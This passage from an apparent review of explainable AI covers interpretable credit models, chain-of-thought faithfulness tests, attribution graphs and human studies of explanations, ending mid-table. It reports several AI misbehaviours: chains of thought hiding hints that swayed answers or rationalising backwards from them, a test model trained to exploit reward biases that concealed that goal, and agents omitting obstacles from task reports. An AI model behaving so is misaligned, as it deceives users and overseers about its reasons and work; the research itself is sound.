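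The guarantees also cover only very small changes. Each pixel of a digit could vary by 0.05 in either direction, and each pixel of a photograph by less than 1% of its range. Allowing larger changes never shortens the shortest explanation. Nobody can take in a rule with 224 conditions, so for images an abductive explanation is close to useless for explaining a decision to a person.

A faster version checks only a sample of cases, such as the training data. Létoffé and colleagues point out that this check is fast for any model, but the guarantee covers only the sampled cases.

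### Readable to whom?

Besold and Uckelman object that additive models explain nothing to the end user. The objection is fair if a lender only publishes the formula, which wouldn't help most applicants, but the lender can also use the formula to write explanations. The sample letter to the refused applicant could add, "Your missed payment counted because your debt was above €20,000." An employee can take that sentence directly from the loan formula and be certain it is true of every applicant with such a debt. With a black box, she would have to infer it from tests that might miss an exception.

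This advantage shrinks as the model grows. If an EBM has 30 curves and dozens of grids, someone has to decide which ones to mention, and the letter can mislead by omission even if every sentence is exact. A readable model makes it easier to write a good explanation for a layperson, but someone still has to write it and test whether people understand it.

### How they do on the four criteria

Small readable models can be communicatively effective for loan officers and auditors, who can work out what any change would do. Applicants need the model translated into plainer terms. Short extracted rules may also help applicants, but a rule explains why the output stayed the same, so it is less useful than a counterfactual to an applicant who wants a different output.

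Scorecards, small trees and additive models best meet the criterion of sufficient accuracy so far, because they don't need a second model that could misdescribe the first. Such a surrogate may match every output of the original model and still give the wrong reasons. Concept bottlenecks share this advantage only if developers can rule out leakage and bypasses. Abductive explanations are exact within their stated ranges, and Anchors is accurate up to an estimated error rate.

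None of these methods guarantees sufficient truth. A readable model can rely on a false pattern, and an exact rule extracted from a bad model only describes that model faithfully. However, experts can notice false patterns more easily in a readable model, as Rudin's work on the electricity grid suggests.

These studies didn't measure epistemic satisfaction. A scorecard shows exactly how the lender reached a score, which may satisfy an applicant who wants to check the arithmetic. But an applicant who asks why a debt above €20,000 should make a missed payment count won't be satisfied, because the model doesn't contain the reason.

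## Explaining large language models: their own accounts and their internal computations

People who use a large language model can't follow its workings as they could a scorecard's. To find out why it gave a particular answer, they can instead read the model's written explanation or study its internal calculations.

Suppose the lender uses a language model that reasons in writing before approving or refusing each application. The refused applicant's file contains a note from a branch manager that reads "Probably a refusal." The model writes three sensible paragraphs about her income and debt without mentioning the note, then refuses her. She would want to know whether it would have approved her without the note, but she can't find that out from the paragraphs.

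### The hint experiment

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. It has a real connection with the answer, because a language model computes each new word from all the words before it, including its own. But the text may still leave out something that influenced the answer. A common test for this has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
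2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought credits the hint.

The result is a proportion:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

The third step matters because a chain of thought has no need to mention a hint that made no difference.

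*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers in response, but their written explanations didn't mention the features.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time. The chains of thought that left out these hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so a longer account isn't necessarily more complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the chains of thought only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its chains of thought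 mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

| Model | Tested by | Share of influential hints credited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's researchers, 2025 | 25% |
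| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic's researchers, 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the kind of hint, as models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

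These percentages depend on how one judges whether a model credited a hint. Young used pattern matching and a panel of three language models. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about someone's opinion, some methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is probably too large to come from the judging alone, but a five-point difference means little.

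Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model's output mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such output would help someone looking for sabotage but not someone who wants to know where a correct answer came from.

### Reasons that don't reach the answer

Many reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a final answer, and a company may show its customers only the answer. Young searched both for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found that answers almost never mention a hint that the chain of thought leaves out.

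Young takes this gap to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The gap could also arise because a final answer is usually a summary that leaves most things out, and because the keyword search counts reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion only to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, the loan applicant would get the final answer, which is the less informative text.

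### Is a missing hint always a fault?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The manager's note might have led the model to look harder at the applicant's debt, which might then have decided the outcome. If so, the paragraphs about debt would correctly describe how the model reached its decision. The paper also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence, so checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint can mislead in both directions. Its experiments used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

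This is partly the old disagreement over whether leaving out a reason makes an explanation unfaithful or just incomplete. Some of the switches may also be accidental, because any extra text can change a borderline answer, and a random switch on a question with four options will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

The objection weakens the claim that the written reasoning is made up, but it doesn't help the applicant much. If the model would have approved her without the note, she has good grounds to complain about the note, even if every sentence about her debt accurately describes the reasoning that followed.

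### Testing an explanation as a prediction

One can also treat a model's explanation as a prediction about other inputs. Suppose the language model has in effect learned the loan formula, and it writes that it refused the loan because of the missed payment. If the lender deletes the missed payment from the file and runs the model again, the model still refuses, so the explanation was misleading. If the model had written that a debt of 20 would have been low enough, the same kind of check would have confirmed it.

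This method is close to Kim's test, except that the examiner checks the explanation directly instead of questioning its audience. The method works for both chains of thought and explanations given on request, but only if they are specific enough to base a prediction on. An explanation such as "I considered your overall financial situation" is not, because it is compatible with any result.

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half probably did little to produce the answer. The effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a 2026 study of "reasoning theater", in which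 models settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

A more reliable approach is to compute the answer from the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, which an ordinary computer then ran. For the loan, the program might subtract debt from income and apply the penalty. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because running it produces the answer. But the model's translation is still a black box, and many questions can't be sensibly translated into code.

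### What a model leaves out of its reports

Language models increasingly carry out long tasks and then report on them, and these reports can also have gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's findings, reports that the new models performed about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other tests of whether models behave as intended.

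OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so unprompted. Such omissions should also be easier to catch than missing reasons, because a missing file normally leaves a trace in the record of what the model did, and a company can compare the report with that record. The branch manager's influence leaves no such trace, which is one reason to look inside the model.

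### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually doesn't stand for one concept, because most of the model's artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think one cause is *superposition*, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

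A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It does three things:

1. It takes the activations *x* from one place in the model.
2. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers called *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given word.
3. It rebuilds the activations from those features, as *x̂*.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

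$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\times(\text{a penalty for active features})$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Training does not require features to mean anything to a person, but many seem to.

The autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from those features to the next ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with *transcoders*. A transcoder takes the activations entering one of the model's processing steps and predicts that step's output, rather than reproducing its own input as an autoencoder does. Researchers can therefore put it in place of that step.

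### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how a model got from one particular prompt to one particular word. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Replace.** They substitute transcoder features for the layers of neurons that process each word. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.
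2. **Correct.** For the prompt under study, they add back whatever the replacement got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also hold attention fixed, the mechanism that moves information between words. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. **Connect.** They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. **Prune.** They remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
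5. **Group.** They label features by hand and combine those that play the same role.
6. **Test.** They suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is how active the earlier feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection. This is much like multiplying a gradient by an input, but between features inside the model. Here the contributions add up exactly (before the later feature's threshold applies), because the researchers have frozen everything that would make the relationship curve.

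Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that didn't go through Texas also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt suggested California, so this is good evidence that the model used its representation of the state to produce the answer.

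### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same model can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The attribution graph shows several paths running in parallel and no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises these paths as two. One estimates the size of the sum, here around 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

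Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing parts of the calculation. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the last-digit path failed, but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept only the last digit of 18. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have led to 92 (6 plus 6 ends in 2), but the model answered 91. When they suppressed the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers, the last-digit path kept working.

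Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanations to match its method.

The school method of carrying the one correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, and a child could learn from it, but it is inaccurate in the sense used for the loan because it doesn't describe what the model did. It would still do well in a test on altered inputs if the model adds correctly, because both would give the same answer to every sum. To distinguish the school method from the model's own, a tester would have to study the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 85, while an error in the model's last-digit path might give 94 or 96.

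### Checking one route against the other

Researchers can check a model's written account of its reasoning against its internal computations. Anthropic did this for two pieces of Claude's reasoning. For a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal features included the intermediate step it had described, computing the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude described doing a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

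Here the internal evidence shows much more than the hint experiment, which establishes only that a hint mattered and that the text left it out. The graph can suggest how the hint shaped the steps. But finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the tools miss part of the computation.

Anthropic also describes an audit of a version of Claude that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting biases in the automated scoring used in training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it. A developer could use the same approach to check a model before release. The test was easier than a real audit in one way, because the model definitely had a hidden goal.

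### How much of the computation a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read at the cost of leaving more out. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for. These are their figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

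| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Besold and Uckelman supposed that an explanation might have to give up some accuracy to become comprehensible, and this table quantifies that tradeoff. Few other methods show the recipient how much accuracy an explanation has lost.

A stricter score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features, without passing through an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 on this measure. For the same prompt, a graph built with a simpler type of transcoder scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 on the stricter measure, so two graphs can be almost equally complete even when much less of the influence in one travels entirely through features.

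Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the original model behaves as the graph predicts. They switched off individual features and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, and found a decent rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the differences between the two grew considerably from layer to layer, so long chains in a graph deserve less confidence than short ones.

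The original graphs also didn't explain attention. They could show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Researchers have since found a way to include attention in the graphs. The graphs were also slow to interpret. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

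### Negative results on features

All this assumes that the features correspond to something the model uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples and take very little compute. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

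*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines other tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simple alternatives achieved similar results. The researchers don't rule out that autoencoders help with something else.

One reply is that a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Nobody would train a probe for the hospital's name on a cancer scan without suspecting the problem, but an autoencoder might produce a feature for it even if nobody did. This is a good reason to want such a tool, but the advantage depends on the autoencoder finding the right features.

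*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This result doesn't refute attribution graphs, because artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model and the graphs use transcoders instead of autoencoders. But transcoders also learn by reconstructing activations from a few active features, and the result shows that this kind of training can miss most of the true features. That makes the experiments on the original model more important.

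### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a group of features that together produce a behaviour. One behaviour can have more than one plausible circuit, just as one refusal had several sets of importance scores.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example with a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With one transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen that activate one another. With the cross-layer transcoders that the researchers prefer, whose features can contribute to every later layer, the chain collapses into features in the first layer. The second graph is much easier to read, but it can't show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, as the first does. If the original model does this too, the second graph is less faithful to it.

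Researchers have also described addition in two overlapping but different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model represents numbers partly by where they fall in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that its behaviour is consistent with a "clock" method that calculates separately in each cycle. Ameisen and colleagues regard the features they found as essentially high- and low-precision versions of this, though some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the cycles. A reader who saw only one description would get a different impression of how the model adds than a reader who saw only the other.

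The model itself may also use several methods at once, as it did for Dallas. Switching one off might then leave the output unchanged because another takes over, even though both normally contribute. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't require every part of a circuit to be necessary for the output.

### Criteria for mechanistic explanations

Ameisen and colleagues judge their graphs by three criteria. A graph is *interpretable* if people can understand it and its features, and *sufficient* if it contains enough to account for the output. It is *mechanistically faithful* if the original model uses the mechanism the graph describes, which researchers test by intervening in the model. The difference between sufficiency and faithfulness is clearer here than in most methods, because adding error nodes guarantees the right output but not the right mechanism.

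Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask what makes one mechanistic explanation better than another that fits the same facts. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework takes its criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian tradition favours explanations that make the evidence probable and were plausible to begin with.
- Thomas Kuhn valued accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
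- David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, so that changing any detail would spoil them.
- The nomological tradition, which includes Hempel, wants general laws.

The framework is useful for choosing between circuits, but an explanation can have most of the virtues it lists and still be false. Carrying the one is a simpler account of how the model adds than the parallel paths, applies to numbers of any length and follows from a general law of arithmetic, but the model doesn't add that way. Virtues like simplicity can therefore help to choose between accounts that have survived experiments on the model, but shouldn't make up for failing those experiments.

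Of the virtues, the addition circuit does quite well on scope, because the same types of feature appear across two-digit sums. It does less well on precision, since it can't explain why suppressing the 9 gives 91.

### The two routes on the four criteria

A written account is easily the more communicative, because it uses ordinary language and the applicant can ask a follow-up question. This makes it closer to the conversations Miller describes than any chart. But if the account attributes the decision to her debt when the manager's note was decisive, she may spend a year working on the wrong problem. An attribution graph would mean nothing to her. A specialist could translate one into a sentence, as Anthropic did for the addition, but not for every applicant if each graph takes hours.

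Neither a model's own account nor a graph of its internal computation is accurate enough on its own for a decision about someone's life. The hint experiments check for one influence that the researchers planted, whereas most real influences are not known in advance. Graphs are closer to the computation and their omissions are more explicit, but they gave no satisfying result for three quarters of prompts.

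Written accounts can meet the criterion of sufficient truth surprisingly well even when they describe the model's computation inaccurately, as the school method shows. This makes them useful for learning about the subject, which is probably what most people who ask a chatbot "why?" want, but it also makes the inaccuracy harder to notice. A graph describes only the model, including any false information the model relies on.

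None of these studies measured epistemic satisfaction. A fluent three-paragraph explanation seems likely to stop an applicant from looking further, whether or not it mentions what decided her case. A graph with a large error node at least gives the specialist a reason to keep looking.

For the refused loan, the lender can avoid most of these problems by using the formula to make the decision and a language model only to write the letter. A program can then check every figure in the letter against the formula, and the lender doesn't have to rely on the model's account of itself.

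## Whether explanations help people: experiments

A lender can test the accuracy of an explanation by running its model again. Communicative effectiveness and epistemic satisfaction depend on who receives the explanation, so researchers must test them with people. Some experiments use explanations to teach people a task and then check how well they do it alone. Others give people advice from an AI, with or without an explanation, and score their decisions.

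### Learning from a machine's rules

To test for Michie's "ultra-strong" level, at which people learn more from a system's explanations than from its training data, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex}=C_{ex}-C$$

where *C<sub>ex</sub>* is the average accuracy on new cases of people who briefly studied an explanation, and *C* is the accuracy of similar people who studied only examples. If the difference is negative, the explanation did harm.

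A 2018 experiment by Muggleton, Besold and others has been described as the first positive result. It involved 43 cognitive science students and an invented chemistry, in which a hidden rule determined which reactions give off heat. A computer had found the rule from examples. Of the 22 students who first tried to find it themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.8 out of 7 questions correctly, and 5.2 after they saw the computer's rule. Practice may account for some of that gain, but the 21 students in the other group, who saw the rule without first trying to find it, still averaged 4.3.

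This is good evidence that people can use a machine's rule they couldn't have found themselves. But the students had all studied logic programming, so the result may not apply to someone who has never read a formal rule.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then tested whether explanations could also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game", because three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect and many adults already play it well. A program learned how to win, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. They mainly compared 58 online participants with middling initial scores, half of whom received the explanations. A "pair" in the table below means two of the three cells needed to win, with the third still free.

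| Position | The program's rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make the winning move | No detectable benefit |
| Winnable in two moves | Create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none | Better results than the group without explanations |
| Winnable in three moves | A longer rule that includes the two-move rule | Worse results than before the training |

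Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". To help, an explanation has to be short enough to learn and take less mental effort to use than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule saves no effort, and people may have learned only part of the three-move rule. The idea is plausible, but three types of position are not much evidence for it. A student sample showed no clear effect, but the researchers could analyse only nine people in it.

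Breaking a long explanation into steps may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) found that people understood more when they learned simpler concepts before harder ones. Adding explanations to this sequence helped them adapt their strategies and perform better.

The earlier experiments relied on explanation templates written by experts. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations instead. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best tests for this split the possible faults roughly in half. With eight possible faults, a test that separates them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits.

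Of 144 people, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations from the language models and 42 read short ones by experts. All participants then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups' results did not differ significantly on any of the problems.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first circuit problem, those with the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than either of the other groups. This is only a hint, because the researchers found it by looking through subgroups after the main test had failed.

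Three language models had rated the generated explanations above simpler alternatives, including the templates that had worked in earlier experiments. Their ratings favoured detail and depth and didn't penalise length enough. Newer models may write better explanations, but developers would still need to test them on people, because high ratings from a language model did not predict learning here.

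### Teaching chess grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people something that no human knew. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal activations by comparing the sequence of moves it preferred with worse ones. They represented each concept as a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

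$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*. Here *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those along a worse one. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.) They kept only concepts that helped another AI to learn and that seemed to be absent from human games.

Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts. In one, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters were shown AlphaZero's moves without any verbal explanation of the concepts.

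They solved puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and new puzzles afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, give these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each solved only 36 to 48 puzzles over three phases, so the fourth's gain is probably a single puzzle. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement could come from practice or easier puzzles. It counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard in chess because the program is so strong. A lender's model can't be assumed to be that good, so loan officers who learned to agree with it more often might only be learning its mistakes.

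### What an explanation adds to advice

Most experiments with explanations test whether they help someone make a decision. Suppose loan officers judge 100 old applications, and the lender knows who repaid. A complete experiment has four conditions, which might produce these results:

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 65 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Officers who see the AI's decision | 76 |
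| Officers who see the decision and an explanation | 77 |

Explained advice raises the officers' accuracy by 12 points, of which 11 come from the advice and one from the explanation. A company selling the system could report only the total. The officers would also have done better by accepting every decision the AI made. Researchers use the term *synergy* for the accuracy of the person and AI together minus that of the better of the two alone, which here is −3 points.

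*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. People performed better with explained AI advice than with no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with AI advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

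Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. But they may not be equally useful to a refused applicant, because a counterfactual shows her what would have to change for her to be accepted. That information has no value to a participant who only has to classify cases.

Medical experts don't necessarily benefit more from explanations than lay people do. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which AI advice helped expert dermatologists no more with explanations than without them. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when human and AI judgments were collected independently and then combined. This method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons across several tasks. It did worse in some comparisons on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

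Fluent explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by neutral or persuasive explanations from a language model. When people saw only the prediction, 24 of 80 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives a lender no reason to make its explanations more persuasive.

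Earlier studies found similar results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school entrance test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no reliable difference to these results.

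### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a loan officer follows it 70% of the time whether or not it is right. She makes 56 correct decisions by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 62.

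Suppose that an explanation makes her follow the AI's advice 90% of the time, again regardless of whether it is right. She now gets 72 + 2 = 74 decisions right, 12 more than before, but she catches two of the AI's 20 errors instead of six. If the lender employs her to catch errors, the explanation has made her worse at her job. An experiment therefore has to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

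*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors, not only their confidence and trust. In its first experiment, participants see the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision, so the researchers can see which one changed a person's mind.

The effect can also depend on the person. Cau and Spano (2025) looked at cases where the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence. Explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people with a low "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard, but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. An average over both groups could therefore show no effect. The result may seem surprising, since people who enjoy thinking should be more likely to examine an explanation critically, but they may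 also be better at finding reasons why a wrong answer makes sense.

### Feeling that one understands

Over-reliance would be less of a problem if people noticed when they had not understood something. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain, using diagrams, how everyday objects work. The participants consistently overrated their understanding. If people misjudge how well they understand familiar objects, they are unlikely to judge reliably whether they understand a credit model.

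Martens and colleagues warn that AI explanations can create the same illusion. They describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation fits what she already believes. That fit makes the advice feel right, and nothing prompts her to check it.

The gap between felt and actual understanding makes epistemic satisfaction a dangerous target on its own. Suppose the lender tests two letters on 100 refused applicants each. It asks whether they understand the refusal, then checks whether they can say what would have led to approval:

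| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Feel they understand, and are right | 50 | 65 |
| Feel they understand, but are wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Feel unsure, but are right | 5 | 15 |
| Feel unsure, and are wrong | 5 | 15 |

More applicants understand letter B (80) than letter A (55), but more are satisfied with letter A (90) than with letter B (70), so a lender that measured only satisfaction would choose A. The worst result in the table is the 40 applicants who are satisfied with letter A but misunderstand it, because they have no reason to ask a question and may spend a year saving for the wrong goal. The 15 who are wrong about letter B but unsure may at least phone the lender.

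Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a model and how well they actually understand it, then comparing the two. Researchers would ask people to rate statements such as "I understand how the model works", test them on the same material, and record their confidence in each answer. The ratings are useful because they help identify people who are confident but wrong. Researchers should also analyse each question separately, because a total score can hide one point that almost everybody misunderstood.

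### Were the tests fair to explanations?

Defenders of explanations can reply that many experiments gave explanations little chance to help. An explanation can lead a person to reject bad advice only if it contains information that she didn't already have and that reveals the error. *Explanations are a Means to an End* analysed explanations from a sentiment task and found almost no such information in them. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people lack.

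This is a good objection to drawing general conclusions from sentiment tasks. It applies to explanations that fail in harder tasks, such as the one for dermatologists, only if someone shows that those explanations also lacked useful information. It also makes developers responsible for finding out what people need before adding an explanation.

Another reply is that participants rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's review. The typical participant attended one session, made about 30 decisions without any practice, and never found out which were correct. Only ten studies included such feedback. The table shows synergy in standard deviations. A negative number means that the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the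 two alone.

| Studies | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Combining explanations with feedback looks promising, but the interval for its effect includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may be responsible for the apparent benefit. Still, it makes sense that people need to see results before they can tell which explanations accompany bad advice.

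Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could train her on old loans with known outcomes, but these would include only people it had approved.

Explanations may also help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task again. If an AI refuses a loan because of a recorded debt of €25,000, an officer can compare that figure with a bank statement in a minute. If it instead shows her a chart with −15 beside "debt", she still has to assess the whole application herself to know whether the refusal is sensible. The Island Game results support this idea indirectly, since explanations helped only where they made the problem easier. But the game tested whether people could learn a strategy, and checking an AI's advice may work differently.

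### Understanding as a set of abilities

An experiment can also miss a benefit by measuring the wrong kind of understanding. Speith and colleagues propose replacing the general question of whether someone understands a system with tests of what she can do. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups. Applied to the refused loan, these might lead to the following questions:

| Ability | A question that tests it |
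|---|---|
| Recognising | What debt did the lender use? |
| Assessing | Is there anything in the decision that you should dispute? |
| Predicting | Would the lender have approved you with a debt of €22,000? |
| Intervening | What could you change to get the loan? |
| Explaining | Why did the lender refuse you, in your own words? |
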